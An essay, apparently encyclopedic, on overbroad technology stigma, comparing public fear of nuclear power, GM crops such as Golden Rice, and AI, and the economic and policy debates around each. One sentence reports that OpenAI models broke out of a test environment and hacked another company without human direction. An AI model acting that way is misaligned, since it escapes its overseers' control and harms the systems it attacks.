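# Overbroad Technology Stigma: Nuclear Power, Genetically Modified Crops and the Case of AI

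## Technology stigma and the cases compared

Technology stigma is the shunning of a technology, place or product for reasons beyond its measured risks. It is overbroad when people shun harmless or useful members of a category because one member is dangerous. The usual example is nuclear power, which shares its physics with the atomic bomb, followed by genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering. According to the legal scholar Gregory Mandel (2005), conflicts over nuclear power, GM crops and nanotechnology consume vast resources and slow technological growth.

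Since 2023, public warnings that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity have brought it into the debate over technology stigma. Some people fear that a taboo on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would extend to medical software and tools that find security flaws. Others think this fear rests on a mistaken history, because reactors lost out because they were too expensive or because the public had good reasons for its distrust. A third group accepts the history but believes a taboo on superintelligence can stay narrow.

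### Stigma, taboo, dread and spillover

In ancient Greece, a stigma was a mark on a person that signified disgrace and warned others of possible danger. Social scientists long applied the word only to people. In the 1990s, risk researchers extended it to chemicals, waste dumps and reactors. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, did much of that work.

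In this literature, a stigmatized thing differs from a merely hazardous one because people expected it to be good. Gowda and Fox (2001), in *The Affect Heuristic*, argue that people shun a stigmatized thing both because it is dangerous and because something that was or should have been good now seems "blemished or tainted". People keep poisonous bleach under the sink without much thought because they never expected it to be wholesome, but a suspect chemical on an apple's skin upsets them far more. Nuclear electricity fits the pattern because its promoters in the 1950s presented it as the peaceful and prosperous use of the atom.

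An ordinary judgment that a risk is too high compares a danger with a benefit, and it should move when either one changes. A driver who thinks a road too icy will take it after the thaw. Stigma moves much less. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Coping with Stigma*, describe a landfill near Los Angeles where a state health survey found no statistical difference in deaths, cancer or liver disease between the neighbours and comparison communities. Many residents went on believing that the site endangered them, and property values suffered. (The example is not quite clean. The landfill smelled, and a buyer may pay less for a house near a bad smell without any belief about cancer.)

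Stigma can be warranted. Kunreuther and Slovic grant that a restaurant that is careless about bacteria deserves its bad name, and its loss of customers may scare other restaurants into better hygiene. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, write that publicity about a risk can produce stigma "whether warranted or not". An argument that people are wrong to stigmatize a technology must therefore show that the stigma is unwarranted, as well as that it exists.

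A taboo is a shared rule that makes an act unthinkable or shameful, whatever its expected benefit. Taboos apply to conduct, while stigma applies to things and places. The best-known modern case is the rule against using nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes Nina Tannenwald, the political scientist who coined the phrase "nuclear taboo", as calling a taboo "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition". Governments only gradually came to treat nuclear weapons as a class apart from other weapons. President Eisenhower, for example, gave commanders authority to use them in urgent situations when they could not reach him. The Watson Institute, a research centre at Brown University, traces the taboo to revulsion at the destruction such weapons cause. A general who never considers a nuclear strike is observing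 the taboo, whereas one who rejects a strike because the fallout would drift over his own troops is making a risk judgment.

Dread, in risk research, is the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and imposed. Psychometric studies try to measure it by asking people to rate hazards on scales. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a case from the 1970s that shows how dread differs from a judgment of risk. California was considering the city of Oxnard for a terminal to receive liquefied natural gas. Opponents had maps of exploding vapour clouds over the city under different winds, based on consultants' scenarios that gave death tolls but no probabilities. Any resident could find their own house under a cloud on at least one map. The state legislature then rewrote its siting rules in a way that excluded Oxnard. The federal regulator estimated the odds of one scenario, with 130,000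 deaths, at one in a number with more than fifty zeros. Residents had some reason to discount that estimate, because no engineering model can support a figure that small, but a decision that considers the deaths and ignores their likelihood does not weigh the risk either.

Spillover occurs when people extend a judgment about one thing to others they associate with it. Slovic and colleagues recount that after radioactive caesium chloride contaminated children in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, hotels elsewhere in the country turned away guests from the city, people stoned cars from the region, and airline pilots refused to fly with its residents on board. Almost none of those travellers had touched the caesium. Psychologists connect such behaviour with the "law of contagion", an old idea from anthropology in which properties seem to pass between things that touch. *Psychological aspects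 of the rejection of recycled water* applies it to people's refusal to drink purified wastewater, where disgust is one component. *Amending the Law of Contagion* argues that physical contact is neither necessary nor sufficient for the transfer, so other links between things, perhaps including a shared name, could also allow it.

Spillover can also be reasonable. If the brakes fail on one model of car, buyers have good reason to suspect every other model with the same brakes. The inference goes wrong when the shared feature is not the one that causes the harm.

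### When stigma is overbroad

Stigma is overbroad when people avoid a useful member of a category because of a danger it does not share, and avoiding it does more harm than it prevents.

A 1989 scare over apples shows how a case can fail on either condition. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a growth regulator used in orchards, could cause cancer, and millions of people stopped buying apples and apple products. Slovic and colleagues report that wholesale apple prices fell by about a third between 1989 and 1990, and that growers nationwide lost more than $100 million in revenue, roughly a tenth.

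Avoiding an apple from an orchard that had never used Alar meets the first condition, because that apple carried no Alar. Avoiding an Alar-treated apple does not meet it. If the chemical was dangerous, the treated apple was too, and a shopper who refused it did not miscategorize it.

The second condition depends on how much harm the boycott prevented. On the evidence available to Kunreuther and Slovic (*Coping with Stigma*, 1999), it prevented very little. The animal studies had used doses large enough to be acutely toxic, and no epidemiological evidence showed that Alar caused cancer in people. Had Alar been a strong carcinogen, shoppers who could not tell treated fruit from untreated would have been right to avoid both. The $100 million also overstates the cost to society, because much of the money not spent on apples presumably went to growers of something else. The same correction applies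 to larger cases, since an industry's loss is a loss to the public only to the extent that the substitute is worse.

Often nobody can apply the second condition at the time. British beef consumption fell 20% by Christmas 1995, after press reports that eating beef might lead to a fatal brain disease, and the authorities later destroyed hundreds of thousands of cattle. Kunreuther and Slovic said the response was either close to a public health miracle or wildly exaggerated, depending on a fact that no one knew when they wrote. The danger turned out to be real. The human form of the disease has since killed nearly 180 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst forecasts of the 1990s, but it is still hard to say how many more would have died if everyone had kept eating beef.

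### Reactors, GM crops and superintelligence

Applying the first condition to the larger cases requires knowing which features the useful thing and the feared thing actually share.

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atom, usually uranium-235 or plutonium-239, when a neutron strikes it. Each split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split more atoms. In a reactor at steady power, the control rods and core design ensure that, on average, exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In a bomb, about two neutrons do, so the number of fissions doubles roughly every hundred-millionth of a second. Eighty doublings take less than a microsecond and split about half a kilogram of uranium. A uranium bomb needs highly concentrated material, typically around 90% uranium-235, while the fuel of most power reactors contains 3% to 5%. A power reactor therefore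 cannot explode like an atomic bomb, but it can overheat, melt and scatter radioactive material. The power and weapons industries also overlap, because a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for weapons, and reactors make plutonium as they run.

Genetic engineering adds, removes or alters chosen genes in a plant. Breeders have long changed the genes of crops by crossing whole plants and, in the twentieth century, by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. A genetic engineer picks a particular gene, often from another species, uses a soil bacterium or tiny metal particles to carry it into plant cells, and grows whole plants from the cells that took it up. One kind of GM maize makes a bacterial protein that kills certain caterpillars. The grain of Golden Rice makes beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The safety of such a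 crop depends on the gene, the plant and the place where it grows, not on the method alone. Genetic engineering has no single dreaded application, comparable to the nuclear bomb, from which fear could obviously have spread to GM crops.

Most of the AI in the news in 2026 is general-purpose AI. These models learn from very large amounts of text, code and images, and can then do many kinds of task, including harmful ones, without being rebuilt for each one. They are better than most people at some of these tasks and unreliable at others. Superintelligence would have few or no such weaknesses. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview with Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts "better chatbots" with systems that could "outperform all humans across every cognitive task".

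No physical quantity comparable to uranium enrichment separates today's AI from superintelligence. Improving a reactor does not turn it into a bomb, but AI companies hope to reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell. Whether today's AI shares the danger of superintelligence therefore depends partly on where its development leads, which scholars dispute. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They ran their search in September 2024, so the review does not cover what later models can do, and they deliberately excluded the blogs and books where much of the argument takes place.

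Two smaller cases are useful comparisons because each is linked to the word "nuclear" or to radiation but has little to do with bombs. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes pictures of the body with magnets and radio waves. Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, and does not make the food radioactive.

| Case | What people associate it with | Some dates |
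|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons, reactor accidents, radioactive waste | 1945: atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. 1954: a Soviet reactor supplies a power grid. 1979: Three Mile Island accident. 1986: Chernobyl. 2011: Fukushima |
| MRI | The word "nuclear", from its older name, nuclear magnetic resonance | 1973: first image. 1977: first scans of the human body. 1980s: hospitals adopt the name without "nuclear" |
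| Food irradiation | Radioactivity | 1963: US regulators allow it for wheat. 1986: fruit and vegetables. 1997: red meat |
| GM crops | Unnatural food, genes that escape into the wild, corporate control of seed | 1983: first GM plants. 1994: a GM tomato reaches US shops. 1996: large-scale planting begins. 2000: scientists announce Golden Rice |
| AI | Superintelligence, loss of human control | 2022: ChatGPT. 2023: open letter for a six-month pause; statement on extinction risk. 2025: Statement on Superintelligence |

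### Four questions in dispute

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether fear spread from the dangerous thing to the useful one, whether that fear caused the losses, whether it was justified, and whether anyone can contain or reverse it.

Public fear of nuclear reactors may come only partly from the bomb. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, Slovic, Flynn and Layman trace the public's images of dread to the discovery of radioactivity, half a century before Hiroshima. Nuclear weapons then tied those images to something real.

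Causation is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody was afraid. Metz argued that stated fear does the economy little harm, because people who tell pollsters they want to live far from nuclear sites go on living near them. Slovic and colleagues replied that people cannot always live where they like, and pointed to Metz's own figure that 80% of the population of the contiguous United States lived within 100 miles of an operating reactor. They added that the growth of Las Vegas did not prove that the plan for a nuclear waste repository at nearby Yucca Mountain had done no harm, since the city might have grown faster without it. This reply is fair, but those who believe stigma did harm lack the same comparison. The evidence is more direct near existing sites. *Risk, Media, and Stigma at Rocky Flats* (Flynn, Peters and colleagues, 1998), a study of a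 nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, connects avoidance with lower property values near nuclear facilities, though a fall in house prices does not show that stigma caused an industry to decline.

Whether stigma is justified depends on what people could have known and on how far the people in charge had earned their trust. In 1989 the US Department of Energy agreed to pay $73 million to the neighbours of its Fernald weapons plant in Ohio, for distress and lost property value after the plant had contaminated the area with uranium. Those neighbours were reacting to actual contamination, not just to the word "nuclear". Superintelligence has no such record because nobody has built it, so both those who are alarmed by it and those who are not have to argue from weaker evidence.

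Kunreuther and Slovic are not hopeful that stigma can be undone, because trust grows slowly, a single mishap can destroy it, and it may never return. In 1990, the publisher of a newspaper near Hanford, a nuclear weapons site in Washington State, proposed renaming the site the "Gable Mountain National Environmental Site" because the old name had become so stigmatized in the region. The new name would not have removed the waste in the ground. People who want a taboo on AI can still choose its wording. The October 2025 Statement, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, calls for a prohibition on "the development of superintelligence" and mentions no other kind of AI.

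## The view that fear condemned useful technologies

Careful wording protects useful AI only if the public keeps to the distinction it draws. Several technology writers believe that the public failed to do this with nuclear power and GM crops, that the failure did great harm, and that the same will happen with AI. The best known of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, calls the obstruction of civilian nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* argues that the antinuclear movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed civilian nuclear power in America", and that opposition to genetic engineering has slowed crops that could help with food security and climate change. Marc Tarpenning, a co-founder of Tesla, likens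 fear of AI to the fear that keeps more nutritious GM crops from farmers. Laursen (2018) reported the same worry about AI in *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash*, four years before ChatGPT was released.

Most of these writers give only part of the argument, but the parts form a causal chain. People come to judge a whole category of technology by one vivid catastrophe. Regulators and courts then demand a proof of safety that nobody can supply. Officials go along because the public blames them for accidents but never for lost benefits. Since nobody sees those lost benefits, nobody campaigns to loosen the rules, and they get tighter after each new accident.

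### A catastrophe that stands for a category

Andreessen thinks a few old stories shape how people see every new machine. He names Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator as figures that haunt people's nightmares, according to *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (Hagy, 2023). *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the fear of AI to nuclear war, which it calls "the progenitor of today's imaginary catastrophes" because nuclear war alone posed a real threat to human existence and later fears followed its pattern.

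James Pethokoukis has said that he cannot find a word to disagree with in Andreessen's manifesto. In *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI*, he relays the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that decades of dystopian films had taught the public to fear AI before it arrived, whereas people had no such preconceptions about the internet in the 1990s. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper from the Abundance Institute, partly blames the press. It traces news coverage from early disputes over copyright and student cheating to what it regards as a panic.

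This step is weaker for AI than for reactors in one respect. People who feared reactors had seen photographs of the two cities that atomic bombs destroyed. The Terminator is fictional, and someone frightened by a killer robot in a film may still let software read a mammogram.

People who hold this view also have less reason now to be confident that the fear is baseless. Tarpenning called the idea of machines acting on their own intentions "pure sci-fi" and said that AI could schedule a haircut or sort photographs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company with no human directing them. This falls far short of exterminating people, but it gives the fear some basis in fact.

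*The Coming Techlash*, by contrast, describes concerns about AI that it calls legitimate, such as those of Texans living beside power plants built for data centres and video-game developers who lost their jobs. It still predicts overbroad stigma, since angry people may reject AI tutors, diagnostic software for rural clinics and traffic control along with the uses that hurt them. But a laid-off developer who dislikes AI is making an ordinary judgment about a technology, based on harm he has suffered. His dislike becomes stigma only if he also rejects the diagnostic software.

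### Demands for proof

The usual name for the demand is the precautionary principle. Quiggin (2023), an economist who criticizes Andreessen's manifesto, defines it as the rule that innovators must show in advance that their innovation will do no harm. The opposite rule lets them go ahead and deals with any damage afterwards. Andreessen lists the principle among his enemies and says that people invented it to stop nuclear power. (The history is doubtful. Most accounts trace the principle to West German environmental law of the 1970s, where air pollution was a leading concern.)

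The complaint has force because operating experience alone cannot quickly show that meltdowns are rare. After N reactor-years without a meltdown, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about three per N reactor-years. Showing that meltdowns happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would therefore take about 30,000 reactor-years without one. A fleet of a hundred reactors would need three centuries to reach that total, and it could never start if regulators required the proof first. Engineers instead calculate the risk from models of how pumps, valves and operators fail, and opponents can always question those models.

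The same arithmetic applies to AI. A chatbot that gives no dangerous help in a million test conversations might still give it three times in a million, and people have far more than a million conversations a day with the most popular chatbots. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which they will not if users are searching for ways to make the model misbehave.

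Goldman adds that regulators cannot judge benefits that nobody has thought of yet. He says regulators in the mid-1990s often admitted that they could not foresee what the internet would become, and held back from regulating it. He thinks regulators of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) are acting on what the technology does now, and will unavoidably prevent some of what it could do later.

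Proof of zero risk is impossible, but that does not show that regulators ask for it. Quiggin points out that the precautionary principle has wide support for new medicines. Drug regulators require trials, then approve medicines with known side effects. Critics who say regulators demand the impossible need cases in which nuclear or GM developers faced a stricter standard, and they do have some. In 2024, for example, a Philippine court stopped the growing of Golden Rice until its developers supplied proof of safety.

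The Lewistown Sentinel's *Nuclear innovation in the age of AI* (2026), a Pennsylvania newspaper editorial, describes how US regulators in 2009 required the containment buildings of planned reactors in Georgia and South Carolina to withstand a direct hit by an aircraft, which raised costs and delayed the work. The editorial exaggerates in calling this a change "mid-construction", because the regulator did not license the Georgia reactors until 2012. The rule was also a response to the September 11 attacks rather than to a nuclear bomb or meltdown. The case is still a fair example of a developer having to meet a standard that did not exist when the design began. AEI's *America’s AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power*, from a free-market think tank, argues more generally that nuclear technology did not fail and that America made it needlessly expensive.

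### Blame for accidents and none for lost benefits

The argument from one-sided blame explains why sensible officials would keep such rules. Suppose an official must decide whether to approve a new technology that has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. On average, approval saves 850 lives. If the official approves it and it goes wrong, there are 500 identifiable victims, an inquiry, and probably a resignation. If the official refuses, 1,000 people may die from existing causes, and their families never learn that a decision could have saved them. An official who cares only about avoiding blame will refuse, even if the chance of disaster falls to 1%.

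Andreessen makes the most extreme version of this argument about AI. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". Others make the same point about reactors, because coal plants often ran in their place and coal smoke kills people. Reason (2024) compares the deaths of three nuclear employees with 4,860 deaths in coal mines over the same period. Coal mines also supplied far more of the country's energy for much of the nuclear age, so a fair comparison would divide the deaths by the energy produced. Even so, nuclear accidents get more attention than mining deaths. Few Americans can name a coal mine, but many can name Three Mile Island, where nobody died in the accident.

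The same incentives explain the tightening. Inquiries after accidents recommend new rules, but a decade without accidents doesn't prompt an inquiry into which rules were unnecessary, and defenders of the rules can always credit them for the lack of accidents. The Lewistown editorial says that regulatory costs understandably rose after Three Mile Island but that "the pendulum has swung too far".

In his version, however, Andreessen counts only the unseen deaths that result when rules block a technology's benefits. He leaves out the deaths that rules prevent, which are just as invisible. If a reactor does not melt down because an inspector insisted on a second pump, nobody knows the names of the people who would have died.

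Lost benefits are also sometimes visible. In 1988 people with AIDS surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon sped up its approvals. The protesters knew what they were missing, but a person whose cancer would have been cured by an undiscovered AI-designed drug has no way of knowing it. The argument that lost benefits go unnoticed is therefore strongest for research that nobody has done yet and weaker for products that people have already used. Some school districts banned AI tools and later reversed themselves, as *The Coming Techlash* itself mentions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules only tighten.

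### One accident and the whole field

Janet Egan and Cole Salvador gave the accident argument its fullest statement in March 2025. In Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, they argue that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could turn the public against AI in general. Software written by AI might contain hidden flaws that hackers exploit, or a model might help a novice make a biological weapon. Voters would then demand restrictions on the whole field, including the AI that helps discover drugs, and China could overtake the United States. Their precedent is the decline in reactor building after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, followed by Japan's decision to halt plans for new reactors after Fukushima and Germany's closure of all 17 of its own. (Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002,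 nine years before Fukushima.)

AI executives share the worry, according to a report in The Economist that Tangermann relays in *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*. Tangermann also quotes the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who said, "The Hindenburg disaster destroyed global interest in airships," and sees a real risk of a similar moment for AI.

The airship is a less helpful precedent than it looks, because aeroplanes were already overtaking airships when the Hindenburg burned in 1937. Two years later, Pan American was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by flying boat. Jet travel, by contrast, survived its early accidents. Two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other in 1954, but by 1958 other jets were crossing the Atlantic on regular schedules. People seem more willing to abandon a technology after an accident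 when they have a substitute, as they did for reactors in coal and gas. Whether AI has a substitute depends on the use. A hospital can go back to having two radiologists read each scan, but a laboratory cannot hire enough people to replace some kinds of model.

Mark Mills, who wrote the book *The Cloud Revolution*, gives a longer list of precedents in City Journal's *Data Center Resistance*. Railways, cars, shopping malls, airports and the chemical industry all met fierce opposition, but it stopped none of them. He calls anti-nuclear activism the "one glaring exception" and takes it as a warning about the present campaign against data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, almost 100 data centre projects met local resistance, and developers dropped some 20 sites. Mills's list could as easily reassure the industry, since by his own count opposition nearly always fails.

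People who oppose data centres because of noise, water use or electricity bills can also do overbroad damage, even if they have no opinion about AI. The same building may run a chatbot and a program that looks for tumours, so cancelling it takes computing power from both. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* makes a related argument that public anger is likely to cut off the talent, money and hardware that AI research depends on. Mills is less worried about this and says the capital will go where people want it.

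### More safety rules or fewer warnings

People who hold this view disagree about where the fear came from, so they give opposite advice. Egan and Salvador blame "successive, preventable accidents" and want to prevent accidents. Libertarian Guide's *We Need More Three Mile Islands*, a reprint of the Reason article that compared deaths from nuclear power and coal mining, says the "fearmongering campaign" after the Three Mile Island accident killed nuclear energy in the United States. On that account, the remedy is to stop frightening people.

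Egan and Salvador asked for what they called lightweight oversight. They wanted the government to keep the staff who test advanced models, collect reports of AI incidents centrally as it does for cyberattacks, and agree with companies in advance on who does what in a crisis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Egan works, developed the case, saying that managing risk is "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". At that stage CNAS wanted officials to plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. By July 2026, as accidents became less hypothetical, Egan and Ruby Scanlon were asking in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) for mandatory incident reports, even on models that companies use only internally, and a much larger budget for government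 testing.

The other camp sees the warnings themselves as the problem. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) says that predictions of doom are wrong and hinder progress on important technology. It favours deregulation over a moratorium as the response to data centres' energy demand. R Street's *We’re Ignoring the Innovation Crash* warns about "the mindset chasing innovators out of the arena". Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, opposes "a policy of fear" and would rely on competition and adaptable laws to reward developers whose products are safe.

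If Egan and Salvador are right about accidents, Frazier's approach has a gap. Companies mostly learn from competition and lawsuits after something has gone wrong, and by then the public may have turned on careful developers too. But to argue for prevention, Egan and Salvador have to describe engineered plagues and crippled power grids to the public whose fear they hope to avoid. They try to manage this difficulty by warning against "speculative fears" in the same essay.

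*The Coming Techlash*, which belongs to neither camp, recommends limiting public funding to narrow goals, publishing evidence of which models help people, and having developers demonstrate tools that solve everyday problems. This advice makes sense if people distrust AI because they have seen little benefit from it, but it would do less to reassure people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

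### What the evidence must bear out

The argument fails if people judged reactors by leaks and waste rather than by association with the bomb, or GM crops by who owned the seed rather than by association with Frankenstein. It also holds only if the lost benefits were large even after subtracting the harm from accidents that caution prevented, and if warnings about superintelligence lower trust in unrelated AI. An opponent could accept all of this and still say that a real chance of human extinction justifies giving up more than the risk of a reactor accident does.

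The argument is most vulnerable on timing. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, points out that the cost of American reactors rose sharply before Three Mile Island, so the reaction to that accident cannot have started the rise. It suggests that earlier regulation is a more likely cause. If so, this would weaken the claim that fear after the accident made reactors expensive. The claim that fear did so through regulation would hold only if fear, rather than ordinary engineering concerns, led to those earlier rules.

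## The views that stigma was a minor cause or was deserved

If reactor costs were already climbing before Three Mile Island, nuclear power may have failed for reasons other than fear. Several energy economists believe it did, and two researchers who study Philippine rice farming believe something similar about Golden Rice. Other critics accept that fear did damage but think people had good reason to distrust the companies and agencies behind both technologies.

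### Expensive reactors and poor harvests

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, report that American utilities made about 40% of their reactor cancellations before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Koomey and Hultman think the main reasons were economic. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year since around 1960, and utilities planned for that rate to continue. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth fell to around 3%. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at 7% growth but rises by only about a third at 3%, so a utility that planned for the higher rate could need only about a third of the new capacity it was building.

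Utilities normally aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. From 1975 to 1984 they had between 30% and 41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt reactor projects in particular because utilities paid interest for years on half-built reactors that earned nothing. A 1978 law let independent companies compete to supply power, so investors rather than captive customers increasingly bore the risk that a project would run over budget.

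Opinion polls fit this account. *Nuclear power and the public* (Ramana, 2011) cites a CBS News poll from 1977, when new orders had almost stopped, in which 69% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants. Support fell to 46% only after Three Mile Island. Fear could still have stopped the orders while most people favoured reactors, because a determined minority can delay a plant in court without persuading the majority. The accident came too late to have caused the early cancellations, but the antinuclear movement started well before 1979 and could have caused them.

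Koomey and Hultman do not rule out that fear had an effect. They list the industry's loss of credibility among their five causes, and they doubt that anyone will ever know exactly how much blame each cause deserves. Hultman and Koomey (2013) also accept that safety worries turned the public against new reactors. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go much further and conclude that the accident itself halted the growth of the American fleet. But they start from the country's goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and utilities had given up on anything like that number before the accident.

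Austria is a harder case for the economists. In November 1978, less than five months before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. The builders had already spent the money, so construction costs cannot explain why the plant never ran. (Some voters may have been voting against the chancellor, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost.)

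Economics explains recent closures better. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner shut it 15 years before its licence expired. In 2021 the US government was forecasting a decline in nuclear power, which the magazine Physics Today attributes partly to cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover make the equivalent argument about Golden Rice. "GMO opponents have not been the problem," Stone said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (2016). Breeders had not managed to make the rice yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Its developers had not yet asked the Philippine regulator for approval, so the regulator could not have refused it. Protesters destroyed a test plot in 2013,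 but Stone points out that it was one small plot among many. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site that supports GM crops, disputes his conclusion in *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice* (2016). It complains that critics "seem to relish" the delays, but that doesn't show that they caused them.

Stone and Glover had a stronger case in 2016 than they have now. The regulator issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024 after 14 opponents filed a challenge, as TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports. Stone had conceded in 2016 that a court suspension "could definitely impact GMO crop development". He has since called it "a sleazy sleight of hand" to blame Greenpeace, one of the challengers, for a crop that is still not ready after 30 years, according to the Center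 for Genetics and Society's *Expert*. His criticism is fair for most of those 30 years, but the 2024 ruling did stop a crop that already had a permit.

Stone and Glover give a better answer in *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, from Washington University in St. Louis. Many families whose children lack vitamin A have no land to grow rice on, and commercial farmers may want payment to plant this one. If so, lifting the ban would change little. PhilRice, the government institute that helped develop the crop, has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. If Stone and Glover are right, few farmers will plant Golden Rice even if PhilRice wins. Poor yields may no longer be the obstacle. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (2026) reports a harvest that matched ordinary rice, although the headline is about high-zinc rice and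 the summary is about Golden Rice.

### Reasons for suspicion

Ramana, a physicist who writes about nuclear policy, expected in 2011 that public opposition would be a major obstacle to any rapid expansion of nuclear power. He does not think this opposition comes from ignorance. He cites a study of students at a university near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, which found no significant relationship between students' knowledge of nuclear power and their opinion of it. The students who supported nuclear power were those who trusted officials to tell the truth and protect the public.

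The nuclear industry's history gave people some reason to distrust it. American nuclear power grew out of the weapons programme, and until the mid-1970s a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made bombs, promoted reactors and decided whether reactors were safe enough to license. In 1965 its experts re-estimated the damage from a severe reactor accident, and the commission kept the results from the public until 1973. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, a history from Ohio State University, suggests that nuclear power "had never fully divorced itself from its military aspects". Whether civilian reactors help countries to build bombs is a separate question.

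Ramana gives later examples. In 2000 a safety inspector found cracked equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. The regulator knew about the crack but let the company run the plant for another two years. (The meltdowns happened because a tsunami flooded the backup generators, not because of the crack.) The day after the tsunami, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Americans that their plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. Checks at all 104 American reactors then found that a significant number had problems that would have made some emergency equipment useless in an accident.

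Ramana also describes reactions that no amount of dishonesty by a company could justify. Hotels turned away Fukushima evacuees, and other children called the evacuees' children vermin. Fishermen near the Kalpakkam nuclear site in India travel about 80 kilometres to sell their catch in Chennai, where buyers do not know where the fish came from.

In the Philippines, the best-known objections of this kind come from MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and nongovernmental organizations. It wants farmers to have "control over genetic resources", as quoted in the Inquirer's *GMO corn farmers in debt*. The country's national academy of science, NAST PHL, says that Filipinos can safely plant and eat Golden Rice, but a farmer who believes this can still worry about who owns the seed.

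Diego dela Cruz Jr, a rice breeder in the network, says in GRAIN's *Asian farmers unite to stop Golden Rice* that the agrochemical company Syngenta owns the patents and will be able to make farmers pay. Manalo, writing for PhilRice, confirms that the inventors assigned Syngenta exclusive rights to the crop, and adds that 32 companies and universities held patents on the techniques involved. But under the inventors' deal, farmers in developing countries who earn less than $10,000 a year from the crop can grow and replant it without paying royalties, so the objection is about what a company might do later.

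MASIPAG's evidence on debt comes from maize. *GM corn farmers lose lands, increase debts says new research*, published by GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops, describes the network's 2013 study. Farmers borrowed at 20% to 40% interest per season from traders who also bought their harvest at a low price. At 40%, an unpaid debt nearly doubles in two seasons. MASIPAG's Fred Paris argues in Lopez's *Farmers did not benefit from GM corn, says advocacy group* that farmers are the most credible judges of the crop because they use it. Farmers know what they owe, but they cannot know how much debt they would have had if they had planted something else.

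Afidchao, Musters and colleagues made that comparison with 114 farmers in Isabela province in *Analysing the farm level economic impact of GM corn in the Philippines* (2014). They found no statistically significant difference in net income between farmers who grew GM maize and those who did not. When they adjusted for other farm inputs, maize with a built-in insecticide gave a better return on investment. This is evidence against the claim that GM seed ruins the typical farmer, though 114 farmers split among four kinds of seed is a small sample. Average income is also a poor guide to who loses their land after a typhoon, because that depends on how much they borrowed to plant.

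Even if MASIPAG is right about maize, applying the same objection to Golden Rice may be spillover, because a company sells the maize for profit, while public institutes bred the rice. The same problem arises with a newer GM rice with extra iron and zinc, also developed by PhilRice and the nonprofit International Rice Research Institute. In June 2026 Kenneth Cagula of MASIPAG told Davao Today that such crops would replace traditional seed with corporate-owned seed and could trap small farmers in debt.

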